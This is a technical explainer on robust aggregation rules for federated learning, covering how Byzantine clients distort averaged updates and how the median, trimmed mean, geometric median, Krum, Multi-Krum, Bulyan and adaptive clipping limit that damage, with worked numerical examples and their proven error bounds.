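# Robust aggregation in federated learning: choosing, configuring and testing the server's rule for combining client updates

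## What the aggregator does and what it has to be told

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties who hold it. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting update to a central server, which uses an aggregation rule, or aggregator, to combine the updates into a new shared model. The usual aggregator is an average, which one faulty or hostile client can shift by any amount in any direction. Robust aggregation rules limit that damage by trimming, rejecting, clipping or down-weighting updates that look unusual. Whoever runs the server must choose each rule's settings without seeing any of the training data.

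McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google proposed federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because phones hold photos and typed text that are useful for training but often too private to upload. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) reported in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that Google and Apple were already using it in their phone keyboards, and that it had been proposed for use among institutions in drug discovery, health records and reinsurance.

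### One round

Training proceeds in rounds, and Avent and colleagues divide a round into five steps:

1. The server picks clients from those available. A phone might be available only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends them the current global model.
3. Each client trains that model on its own data, typically by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections that lower the model's error.
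4. The server collects the clients' updates and aggregates them.
5. The server adds the aggregate to the global model.

An update here means the client's locally trained parameters minus the global model it started from. It is a vector with one number per parameter, and even the small network that McMahan and colleagues used to recognise handwritten digits had 1,663,370 of them. With w for the global model, u for an update and A for the aggregator, a round comes down to one line, which Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, write in much this form:

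```
new w = w + A(u₁, …, uₙ)
```

Robust aggregation is about the choice of A. If A is an average, the procedure is FedAvg (federated averaging), the standard rule. FedAvg usually weights each client by its data share, which is its number of training examples divided by the total. The shares must add up to one over the clients that trained in that round. The pseudocode that McMahan and colleagues printed in the 2017 conference proceedings sums over every client in the federation, although only a random sample has trained, so anyone who builds a server from it must rescale the weights to the sample.

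Averaging separately trained networks can produce a good model if they start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two networks was a bad model when they started from different random parameters, but it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone when they started from the same ones. Step 2 gives clients the same starting parameters in every round, so the average of the honest clients' updates is useful. A robust rule is meant to approximate that average when the server doesn't know which clients are honest.

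Federations come in two sizes that call for different configurations. In a cross-silo federation, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks. Avent and colleagues give 2 to 100 clients as typical. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) also puts the number within a hundred, while *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds. In a cross-device federation, the clients are phones or other devices. Avent and colleagues estimate a population of a million to ten billion, from which the server picks 50 to 5,000 for a round.

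One bad hospital in ten contributes a tenth of an equally weighted average. It also takes part in most rounds, so it can watch the model change and adjust its updates, whereas a bad phone may take part in only one round of the whole training run. But the server can recognise a hospital from one round to the next. Phones generally have no usable identifiers, so the server can't use a rule that relies on their track records.

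### Why the mean fails

Suppose seven clients with equal weights send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 50 for a single parameter. The mean is 8.06, but without the last client it would be 1.07. That client has made the server's step more than seven times too long, and a larger update would have made it longer still.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single client can make any weighted average come out at any value it chooses, provided every client's weight is non-zero. The client subtracts everyone else's weighted contributions from its target and divides the result by its own weight. In the example, the six honest updates add up to 6.4, so the seventh client can turn the average into −1, and move the parameter backwards, by sending 7 × (−1) − 6.4 = −13.4. An attacker needs to know the other updates to hit a target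 exactly, but not to ruin the model. Reducing a client's weight doesn't prevent the attack, because a client with one per cent of the weight only has to send a number a hundred times as large as the contribution it wants to make.

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything. The term comes from a 1982 fault model in distributed computing and does not imply malice. In *ByzFL*, González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) list hardware and software failures and corrupted local data alongside deliberate attack. The mathematics assumes the worst of these. Blanchard and colleagues, for instance, assume that Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule and every honest update, and can act together. A broken scanner or a mislabelled dataset can do much less than that, but a guarantee that holds in the worst case also covers the milder ones.

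A round has n clients, of which f are Byzantine. The operator does not know f, so the aggregator uses an assumed number, f̂ ("f-hat"), which is how many Byzantine clients the rule is configured to withstand. Chen and colleagues keep f and f̂ strictly separate, which avoids much confusion. In the example, n is 7, f is 1, and f̂ is whatever value is set in the configuration file.

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of Byzantine clients, or of the weight they hold, that can move its output without limit. With seven clients, a single Byzantine client can do this to the mean. The median, the middle value in order of size, tolerates a much larger share. Blanchard and colleagues note that it always lies between values sent by honest clients as long as fewer than half the values are Byzantine. In this example, the median is 1.1 whether the last client sends 50 or 5,000.

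No aggregation rule can guarantee an accurate result when half or more of the clients are Byzantine. Suppose two of four clients send 1 and the other two send 50. The right answer is 1 if the first pair is honest and 50 if the second pair is. The server receives the same four numbers in both cases, so it must produce the same output, which is far off in at least one of them. Adding clients or using a better formula does not help as long as the Byzantine half can imitate an honest half with different data. Almost every theorem on the subject therefore requires that fewer than half the clients be Byzantine (f < n/2). A federation of two institutions cannot protect itself this way at all, and a federation of three can withstand at most one bad member.

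The argument holds only if the server has nothing but the updates. A server with its own trustworthy test data could try out each update and break the tie. Chen and colleagues mention such methods but add that they are not always practical, because good enough test data may resemble the clients' private data.

### How much error a robust rule may make

The breakdown point tells an operator whether the damage has a limit. It does not tell how large the damage can be below that limit, and for this the field has settled on a definition from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. For f < n/2, an aggregator A is (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates u₁, …, uₙ and any set S of n − f clients,

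```
‖A(u₁, …, uₙ) − ū_S‖²  ≤  κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i in S} ‖uᵢ − ū_S‖²
```

where ū_S is the plain average of the updates in S, |S| is the number of clients in S, and the double bars measure the length of a vector. Think of S as the honest clients. The left side is then the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average. On the right, κ (kappa) multiplies the variance of the honest updates, that is, their average squared distance from their own mean. The formula has to hold for every possible S because the server does not know which one is the honest set.

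So the error the definition permits grows with the spread of the honest updates. In the example, the honest variance is 0.039, and the mean misses the honest average by 6.99, a squared error of about 48.9. The mean would need a κ of roughly 1,257 to satisfy the definition in this one round. A larger attack would require a larger κ, so the mean is not (f, κ)-robust for any κ when f is at least 1.

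κ cannot be zero either. Allouah and colleagues show that no rule achieves a κ below f/(n − 2f). Why this should be so is easiest to see when n − f clients send 0 and f clients send some other value x. If all the zeros are honest, the honest variance is nil and the formula forces the output to be exactly 0. But the f clients that sent x may be honest, and f of those that sent 0 may be the Byzantine ones. The honest average is then fx/(n − f), the honest variance is f(n − 2f)x²/(n − f)², and an output of 0 satisfies the formula only if κ is at least f/(n − 2f). For seven clients this floor is 0.2 with one Byzantine client, 0.67 with two and 3 with three.

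In the example with seven numbers, if the client that sent 50 is Byzantine, a rule with κ = 0.2 must land within 0.09 of the honest average. If that client is instead an honest hospital with very unusual patients, and the one that sent 0.8 has the broken software, the honest average is 9.27. A robust rule will still return something near 1.1, which discards the hospital's data. The definition permits this because the honest variance has risen to 332, which raises the allowed error to about 8.1.

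Heterogeneity is the difference between honest clients' data, which makes their updates differ. Allouah and colleagues measure it by G², an upper limit on the variance of the honest clients' gradients (the directions in which each client's error rises fastest) at any stage of training. They prove that after T rounds the squared gradient of the honest clients' average error, which would be zero for a perfectly trained model, is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. More rounds therefore shrink the second term but not the first. The proof covers a scheme simpler than FedAvg, where each client sends one exact gradient per round, but under FedAvg too, more rounds probably won't make up for a high κ or very different clients.

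Comparing rules by their published κ can mislead, because a rule that is (f, κ)-robust for one κ is also (f, κ)-robust for every larger one. A high published value may therefore reflect a loose proof more than a weak rule. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Byzantine Machine Learning* and define κ* as the smallest κ for which a rule is robust. Even κ* is hard to determine. For Krum, which outputs the single update closest to its neighbours, their bounds put κ* between 1 and 7 when n = 7 and f = 1.

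The formula limits how far the output can move from the honest average, but it does not measure how that movement affects the model. An untargeted attack tries to lower the model's overall accuracy, which usually requires moving the model a long way. A backdoor changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest intact. Avent and colleagues' survey gives the example of an image classifier that learns to label green cars as birds but remains good at everything else. The updates that plant a backdoor can look and largely behave like honest ones, and the survey reports that defences against untargeted attacks often fail against backdoors. A small κ is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness to backdoors than to untargeted attacks.

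### The settings and the two errors

A robust rule can fail by accepting bad updates or by rejecting honest ones, and most settings trade one error against the other. Few rules need all five settings below, and some settings belong more to the server than to the rule, but an operator has to know the value of each one that applies.

| Setting | Bad updates get in when… | Honest updates lose out when… |
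|---|---|---|
| f̂, the assumed number of Byzantine clients | f̂ is below the true f | f̂ is above f, and the rule discards more than it needs to |
| Number of updates kept | it exceeds n − f, so that at least one Byzantine update is always among them | it is so small that most honest clients have no say |
| Cutoff for an update's length or distance | it is high enough for harmful updates to pass | it lies below the normal range of honest updates |
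| Client weights | they follow data shares, and a Byzantine client has or claims a large one | they are equal, and a large honest institution counts no more than a tiny one |
| Clients sampled per round | a small sample happens to contain many Byzantine clients | a small sample leaves a client with rare data without others like it |

The two errors are not equally easy to detect. A wrecked model is hard to miss, but a model that has stopped learning from one hospital may still score well on average. González and colleagues warn that when clients' data differ strongly, robust rules can mistake honest updates for outliers and slow or spoil the training.

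This can happen even when f̂ is right. ByzFL, an open-source Python library described by González and colleagues, includes a demonstration in which three honest clients send 1, 4 and 7 for the first parameter. One Byzantine client sends their average with the sign reversed, −4. The operator correctly sets f̂ to 1. The rule is a trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. It returns 2.5, while the honest average is 4. Although the rule dropped the −4, the result is still 1.5 too low because the rule also dropped the honest 7.

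## Choosing a rule: medians, trimmed means and nearest-neighbour selection

Six well-studied rules can replace the plain average. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean combine updates one parameter at a time. The geometric median, Krum and Multi-Krum compare whole updates by the distance between them, and Bulyan uses both approaches in turn. In the example with seven clients, all six rules return a value between 1.0 and 1.12 with f̂ = 1, close to the honest average of 1.07. They differ in how many clients they need, how much information from honest clients they discard and how large an error their proofs allow.

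### One parameter at a time

For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values it received for each parameter and takes the middle one, which is 1.1 in the seven-value example. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) defines the median for even n as the average of the two middle values. The rule has no setting for the number of Byzantine clients, f, and works as long as n is at least 2f + 1.

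The trimmed mean discards the f̂ smallest and the f̂ largest values for each parameter and averages the rest:

```
trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / (n − 2f̂)
```

With f̂ = 1, the trimmed mean discards 0.8 and 50 and averages the other five values, giving 5.6/5 = 1.12. At least one value has to remain, so n must be at least 2f̂ + 1. If exactly one remains, as with seven clients and f̂ = 3, the trimmed mean is the median.

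Papers define the trimming setting, β, differently. Fang and colleagues use it for the number of values removed from each end, while *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) uses it for the fraction of clients' values removed from each end. Under the second definition, a β of 0.1 discards a fifth of the values in total.

Both rules take little computation. Sorting n updates takes roughly n log n operations per parameter, so the work grows linearly with model size. Memory can be the tighter limit, because a server that averages keeps only a running total, while one that sorts must keep every update until the last one arrives. For 5,000 phones and the digit recogniser with 1,663,370 parameters, the stored updates take up about 33 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

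A coordinate-wise rule can return a vector that no client sent. Suppose three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each raising a different parameter. Two of the three values for each parameter are 0, so the median is (0, 0, 0) and the model does not change. The trimmed mean with f̂ = 1 gives the same result. No weighted average of the three updates could, because its entries always add up to 1.

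On the other hand, these rules seldom discard a client's entire update. In the running example, the trimmed mean discards two values in seven for every parameter, but the discarded values can come from different clients for different parameters. A hospital with an unusual value in one layer of the network may still contribute to all the other layers.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how accurate the two rules are when all honest clients draw their data from the same source. Up to constants and logarithms, the trimmed mean's error is α/√N + 1/√(nN), where α is the Byzantine share of the clients, n is the number of clients and N is the number of training examples each client holds. No rule can achieve a lower order of error. The median's error has an additional 1/N term, but its proof needs weaker assumptions. This term exceeds 1/√(nN)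 only when there are more clients than examples per client, which can happen with phones but is unlikely with hospitals. Fang and colleagues warn against reading too much into such rates because they hide constant factors, and a constant of 100 would matter a great deal in practice.

Both coordinate-wise rules can also lose accuracy because they ignore how parameters vary together. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) considers honest updates whose variance is at most σ² in any single direction. In the worst case, the error of both rules is then of order σ√(αd), where d is the number of parameters, while the best known rules achieve order σ√α. The two differ by a factor of √d, which is about 1,290 for the digit recogniser. This loss is not visible in κ, which is defined by comparing the error with the variance summed over all parameters,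 and that sum can be as large as dσ².

### The geometric median

The geometric median extends the idea of a middle value to whole vectors. It is the point z with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the updates:

```
minimise over z:   Σ aᵢ · ‖z − uᵢ‖
```

Here aᵢ is client i's weight. Because the distances are not squared, each client pulls on z with a force equal to its weight, however far away its update is, so the client that sent 50 pulls no harder than the one that sent 1.4. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the example again gives 1.1. With several parameters, it is always some weighted average of the updates, as Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) note in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*. For the three clients that each raised a different parameter, it is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean.

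No formula gives the answer directly. The usual method is the Weiszfeld iteration, which repeatedly averages the updates, each time with weights inversely proportional to their distance from the current estimate:

```
new z = Σ (aᵢ / ‖z − uᵢ‖) · uᵢ  ÷  Σ (aᵢ / ‖z − uᵢ‖)
```

The first estimate is the mean, 8.06. The six honest updates are about 7 away from it and the Byzantine update is about 42 away, so the Byzantine update gets roughly a sixth of an honest client's weight. The next estimates are 2.39, 1.32, 1.23 and 1.18, gradually approaching 1.1. An operator therefore has to set either a number of steps or a tolerance at which to stop. Setting a small minimum value for the distances prevents the formula from dividing by zero when an estimate exactly equals an update.

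Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) proposed a numerically stable version of this iteration in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. Each step takes about as much computation as one average, n·d operations. The method uses only weighted sums, so it can run under secure aggregation, with about three times the communication of FedAvg.

Pillutla and colleagues stress that the rule needs no estimate of how many updates are corrupt. It breaks down only when corrupt updates hold half of the total weight. That is half of the weight, not half of the clients, so one institution with most of the data can break it if the weights follow data shares. Below one half they use a classical bound. If Byzantine clients hold a share θ of the weight, the geometric median lies no farther from the honest average than

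```
2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ)  ×  the distance from that average to the farthest honest update
```

The factor is 2.4 at θ = 1/7 (one client in seven), 6 at θ = 0.4 and 11 at θ = 0.45. In the example, the farthest honest update is 0.33 from the average, so the bound allows an error of 0.8, but the actual error is 0.03.

### Krum: one update and nothing else

Krum grew out of a simpler rule, in which the server chooses the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, on the assumption that such an update is reasonable. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this rule withstands one Byzantine client but not two. Suppose five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. One Byzantine client sends 100, and a second sends 17.5, the mean of all seven values. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server picks 17.5.

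Krum avoids this by ignoring the updates that are far away:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, add up the n − f̂ − 2 smallest squared distances to other updates. The sum is its score.
3. Output the update with the lowest score.

With seven clients and f̂ = 1, each score covers four neighbours.

| Update | Squared distances to its four nearest neighbours | Score |
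|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 1.4 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 2,361.96 + 2,381.44 + 2,391.21 + 2,401.00 | 9,535.61 |

Krum outputs 1.0. It keeps that client's entire update and discards the other six, five of which are honest. The model moves in a direction that is useful to a real client, but the update carries all the noise of that client's data because Krum doesn't average it with the others.

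Krum needs n to be at least 2f̂ + 3, a condition that *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) also gives. If n were only 2f + 1, each score would cover just f − 1 neighbours. The f Byzantine clients could then send identical vectors and each score zero, so Krum would select one of them.

Allouah and colleagues analyse a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour, n − f̂ − 1 besides the update itself. This lowers the minimum number of clients to 2f̂ + 1, because every Byzantine client's score then includes at least one honest neighbour. The extra neighbour can also change the output, so two correct implementations of "Krum" can return different models. With five neighbours in the example, 1.0 scores 0.26 and 1.1 scores 0.24, so this version outputs 1.1.

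The convergence proof for the original version also requires honest clients to agree closely. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the noise, meaning the typical distance between an honest client's gradient and the true one, is smaller than the true gradient's length divided by a factor η(n, f). For seven clients and f = 1, that factor is √18, or about 4.2, so the noise must stay below 24 per cent of the true gradient's length. Late in training, the true gradient approaches zero but the noise may not. The proof therefore guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the error is nearly flat, and inside that region Byzantine clients can exploit the noise to influence which update the rule selects.

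Picking a whole update has another weakness, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) describe in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*. Corruption, such as transmission errors, can affect different parameters in different clients' updates. If every update has one damaged parameter, a different one for each client, any rule that outputs one of the updates must output a damaged one. A coordinate-wise median can still work, because at most one of the n clients' values for each parameter is bad.

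Krum computes the distance between every pair of updates, so its running time grows as n²(d + log n). Ten hospitals give only 45 pairs. With the digit recogniser, 50 phones give 1,225 pairs and require about two billion subtractions per round, which is still manageable, but 5,000 phones require about 21 trillion.

### Multi-Krum: the average of the best-scoring updates

Multi-Krum computes the same scores as Krum but averages the m updates with the lowest scores, so m = 1 gives Krum and m = n gives the mean. The usual choice is m = n − f̂, which is six in the example. This excludes only the update of 50, and the result is 6.4/6 ≈ 1.07, the average of the honest updates.

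Blanchard and colleagues proposed a slower version in 2017, in which the server runs Krum, removes the winner and repeats on the remaining updates until it has selected m. They sketched a proof, but only for large n and for n − m > 2f + 2, which would limit m to two with seven clients and f = 1. They also mentioned the faster method that most people now mean by Multi-Krum, which scores the updates once and takes the best m, but they left its robustness as an open question.

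### Bulyan: a second filter for large models

Krum compares updates only by the distance between them, so in a large model it can miss a gross error in a single parameter. Suppose honest updates scatter around their average with standard deviation s in each of d parameters. Two honest updates then lie about s√(2d) apart. A Byzantine client sends the honest average with a·s added to one parameter. This update lies about s√(d + a²) from an honest update, so if a is at most √d, it is at least as close to the honest updates as they typically are to each other. In the digit recogniser, Krum could therefore select an update with one parameter 1,290 standard deviations from the honest average.

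Bulyan adds a filter that would catch this. *FedGraM* (2025) describes its two stages:

1. Apply Krum, or another base rule, repeatedly. Move the chosen update to a shortlist each time, until the shortlist holds θ = n − 2f̂ updates.
2. For each parameter, find the median of the shortlisted values and average the β = θ − 2f̂ values closest to it.

The parameter that was 1,290 standard deviations out would pass the first stage but fail the second, because it is far from the median. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that Bulyan leaves a Byzantine client leeway on the order of 1/√d.

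In the example, θ is 5 and β is 3. With repeated selection, only three updates would remain for the fifth pass, so Krum would count 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbours and give every update a score of zero. Ranking the updates once avoids this problem. The five lowest scores in the table above belong to 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Their median is 1.0, and the three values closest to it are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so the output is the mean of those three, 1.0.

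Bulyan needs many clients because it discards updates in two rounds. The number of clients, n, must be at least 4f̂ + 3, or seven clients to withstand one Byzantine client, eleven for two and 43 for ten. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) explains that this minimum leaves enough updates for each run of the base rule and an honest majority on the shortlist. With exactly 4f + 3 clients, the shortlist has 2f + 3 places, and Byzantine clients can take at most f of them.

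Bulyan also requires a lot of computation. Fang and colleagues judged it unscalable because it runs Krum many times in each round. A server can reuse the pairwise distances across those runs, but it must still compute them once. The second filter doesn't stop every attack either. *A Little Is Enough* argues that modest shifts which get past both Krum and the trimmed mean will also get past Bulyan, because Bulyan combines the two.

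### What the proofs guarantee

Most of these rules can be compared by their coefficient κ, which limits a rule's squared error relative to the honest variance. Allouah and colleagues proved upper limits on κ for the trimmed mean, both medians and Krum. In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues tightened the limit for Krum and added one for Multi-Krum. The last two columns show the range in which each rule's smallest possible κ must lie when f̂ equals the true f.

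| Rule | Proven upper limit on κ | 7 clients, f = 1 | 100 clients, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule (lower bound) | none; κ is at least f/(n − 2f) | at least 0.20 | at least 0.13 |
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.20 to 1.44 | 0.13 to 0.84 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 1.00 to 5.76 | 1.00 to 5.06 |
| Geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 1.00 to 5.76 | 1.00 to 5.06 |
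| Krum | 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 1.00 to 6.99 | 1.20 to 6.56 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))²/(n − 2f) | 0.80 to 3.29 | 0.50 to 2.62 |

These ranges overlap for seven clients, so the proofs do not show which rule is best there. With a hundred clients, ten of them Byzantine, the proofs show that the trimmed mean's κ is at most 0.84, while κ for Krum and both medians is at least 1. Multi-Krum's κ could be higher or lower than the trimmed mean's. Bulyan is missing because these proofs do not cover it. Fang and colleagues mention only that it has a convergence guarantee under certain assumptions.

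The medians and Krum do badly even with few Byzantine clients. Allouah and colleagues give an example in which half the honest clients send −1 and the other half send 1, so the honest average is 0 and the variance is 1. A single Byzantine client that sends 1 creates a majority, and the median, the geometric median and Krum all output 1. The squared error equals the variance, so κ is at least 1, no matter how many honest clients there are. A trimmed mean would barely move, because it still averages most of the −1s with most of the 1s. One remedy is to average each update with its nearest neighbours before applying the rule, which matters most when clients' data differ.

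Averaging also reduces ordinary noise. In the analysis by Farhadkhani and colleagues, when few clients are Byzantine, adding clients lowers the bound on the training error if the server uses the trimmed mean, but raises it if the server uses Krum or either median. These are worst-case bounds. For bell-shaped noise, a median does get more accurate with more clients, though it needs more of them than a mean does to reach the same accuracy.

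### How much the Multi-Krum theory adds

Multi-Krum had been popular for years before Bareilles and colleagues proved an upper limit on its κ. They list a dozen or so papers that prefer it to Krum, and several comparisons in which it was both more robust and faster to train. Their limit holds for every m up to n − f. It equals Krum's for small m, and beyond a certain point it falls as m grows. With seven clients and f = 1, it is 6.99 up to m = 3, then 5.17, 4.03 and 3.29 for m = 4, 5 and 6. When Byzantine clients are a tiny minority, the limit starts to fall once m reaches about 17 per cent of the clients. The practical advice is to set m to n − f̂, which gives the lowest limit.

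They also proved that Multi-Krum with this m cannot reach the lower bound for rules in general. If n is greater than 3f, its κ is at least 4f/(n − 2f), four times that bound, because an attacker can make the rule discard an honest update instead of a Byzantine one. For example, if the last of the seven clients sends 0.7 instead of 50, its score is 0.30, while the honest 1.4 still scores 0.54, so Multi-Krum drops the honest client and keeps the Byzantine one. The result is 5.7/6 = 0.95, while the trimmed mean and the median both return 1.0. The plain mean, at 1.01, is closest to the honest average of 1.07, so a robust rule that helps against large errors can be less accurate than the plain mean when errors are small.

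Bareilles and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but this needs a qualification. Farhadkhani and colleagues had already proved a guarantee in 2022 for the same one-pass rule, in terms of the largest distance between two honest updates instead of their variance. With m = n − f, the output lies within λ times that distance of the honest average, where

```
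λ = (f/(n − f)) · (1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f)))
```

The squared distance between two honest updates is at most 2(n − f) times the honest variance, so this older result implies that κ is at most 2(n − f)λ². For seven clients and f = 1, this limit is 1.46, less than half the 2026 limit. For a hundred clients and f = 10, it is 9.4, far above the 2026 limit of 2.62. The 2026 theorem is therefore most useful when there are several Byzantine clients, while the 2022 result is stronger when there is only one.

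Both proofs apply to scores that count n − f̂ − 1 neighbours besides the update itself, whereas the original Krum counts n − f̂ − 2. An operator who wants to rely on the proofs should check which version the software computes.

### Comparing the six rules

On theory alone, the trimmed mean is a sensible starting point for an operator who can justify a value of f̂. The effect of a wrong value needs separate treatment. Multi-Krum is a reasonable alternative if Byzantine updates are likely to be far from honest ones as a whole. The geometric median suits a server that has no estimate of f or can see only sums. Krum is hard to recommend because Multi-Krum uses more honest clients with almost no extra computation.

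| Rule | Settings needed | Minimum n | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | None | 2f + 1 | Cheap; no f̂ to get wrong | κ stays near 1 or above even with few Byzantine clients; can output a vector no client sent |
| Trimmed mean | f̂, or a share to trim at each end | 2f̂ + 1 | Cheap; lowest proven κ when f is a small share of n | Needs f̂; always discards 2f̂ values per parameter, honest or not |
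| Geometric median | Client weights; number of steps or tolerance | 2f + 1 with equal weights | No f̂; can run on sums alone | Approximate; κ no better than the median's; fails if one bad client holds half the weight |
| Krum | f̂ | 2f̂ + 3 (2f̂ + 1 if scores count one more neighbour) | Output is a real client's update | Discards all other clients; one bad parameter can hide in a large model; cost grows with n² |
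| Multi-Krum | f̂ and m, usually n − f̂ | 2f̂ + 3 (2f̂ + 1 if scores count one more neighbour) | Keeps most honest updates; has a proven κ | A Byzantine update close to the honest ones can displace an honest outlier; cost grows with n² |
| Bulyan | f̂; base rule, usually Krum | 4f̂ + 3 | Catches single extreme parameters that Krum misses | Needs the most clients; expensive; discards honest updates twice |

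## Setting a cutoff: clipping, zeroing, similarity and clustering filters

Four of the six rules above need f̂, but the rules in this section need a cutoff instead. The server measures a property of each update, such as its length or direction, and shrinks, down-weights or drops the update if the measurement is beyond the cutoff. In a round without extreme updates, a well-placed fixed cutoff changes nothing, while a trimmed mean still discards 2f̂ values per parameter. But the cutoff has to suit the honest updates, whose lengths depend on the model, the data and the stage of training.

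### Clipping to a fixed length

Norm clipping shortens every update longer than a radius C to exactly C, keeps its direction and then averages the results:

```
clipped u = u · min(1, C/‖u‖)
```

The table gives the clipped mean at five radii for the seven-client example, in which the honest clients' updates average 1.07. It covers both the original case, where the seventh client sends 50, and a case where it sends −50.

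| Radius C | Seventh client sends 50 | Seventh client sends −50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 2.34 | −0.51 |
| 100 | 8.06 | −6.23 |

With C = 0.1, the server clips all seven updates, and the model moves in the right direction at less than a tenth of the proper speed. With C = 100, the server clips none of them. A radius of 10 still lets one client reverse the step, even though it is much smaller than an update of 50.

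An operator can partly make up for a small radius by raising the server learning rate, the number by which the server multiplies the aggregate before adding it to the model. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) tried rates up to ten times as high as without clipping and never needed the full tenfold increase. A higher rate also magnifies whatever Byzantine clients contribute. It can't restore differences that clipping has removed, so with C = 0.1 the client that sent 1.4 still has no more influence than the one that sent 0.8.

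With equal weights, f Byzantine clients can contribute at most fC/n to the average. The average can't be longer than C even if every client is Byzantine, so clipping limits the damage in one round without any assumption about f. But over 1,000 rounds, one client in seven could move the model by up to 143C unless the honest updates counteract it. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) adds that if C is too large, an attacker can scale a backdoor update up to length C.

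Suitable radii differ widely between tasks. Andrew and colleagues tracked the 10th and 90th percentiles of update lengths on six standard tasks. The lengths ran from 0.28 to 0.85 for recognising handwritten characters, from 0.30 to 1.6 for predicting the next word in Stack Overflow posts, and from 16 to 135 for a second task built from Stack Overflow data. A radius copied from another project may therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred. It may also become too large during training, because honest updates get shorter, as Nguyen and colleagues observed on three datasets.

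### A threshold that follows the updates

Adaptive clipping adjusts the radius after every round. The operator chooses a target quantile γ, the share of updates that should be no longer than C. With b for the share that was no longer than C in the latest round, Andrew and colleagues use

```
new C = C · exp(−η(b − γ))
```

C grows when too few updates fit within it (b is below γ) and shrinks when too many do. The learning rate η sets how fast C changes. Because the formula multiplies C, it can correct a starting value that is wrong by orders of magnitude.

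TensorFlow Federated, an open-source library, applies this formula twice in its function `robust_aggregator`, once for clipping and once for zeroing. Zeroing replaces a whole update with zeros if its largest entry, ignoring the sign, exceeds a threshold. TensorFlow's *Tuning recommended aggregations for learning* gives the defaults:

| | Zeroing | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The update's largest entry | The update's length |
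| Starting estimate Q | 10 | 1.0 |
| Target quantile γ | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| Learning rate η | ln 10, about 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Threshold | 2Q + 1 | Q |

TensorFlow's reference page shows that the function enables zeroing and clipping by default and also weights the mean. Zeroing comes first and is meant for corrupted data, while clipping is meant for milder outliers.

Suppose each of the seven clients sends the same update in every round, and take clipping alone first. The radius starts at 1.0, and three of the seven updates are no longer than that, so b is 0.43 and the new radius is exp(0.2 × 0.37) = 1.08. Three updates also fit within 1.08, so the next radius is 1.16. Four fit within 1.16, so the one after that is 1.21. The radius then rises gradually to about 1.4, the length of the longest honest update. At that radius, the update of 50 is clipped to 1.4 and the mean is 1.11.

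Zeroing behaves differently. Six of the seven values lie below the starting estimate of 10, so b is 0.86, which is less than the target of 0.98. The estimate therefore grows by a third every round:

| Round | Estimate Q | Threshold 2Q + 1 | What happens to the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 21.0 | The server zeroes it |
| 2 | 13.3 | 27.5 | The server zeroes it |
| 3 | 17.6 | 36.2 | The server zeroes it |
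| 4 | 23.4 | 47.7 | The server zeroes it |
| 5 | 31.0 | 63.0 | It passes |

The default allows 2 per cent of clients to lie above the estimate, but in a round of seven clients, one client is 14 per cent. When rounds have fewer than 50 clients, a single client that keeps sending huge values can raise the zeroing threshold without limit, and only the clipping step then limits its influence. A small federation could set the target quantile to 0.5 and use a larger multiplier, which ties the threshold to the typical client.

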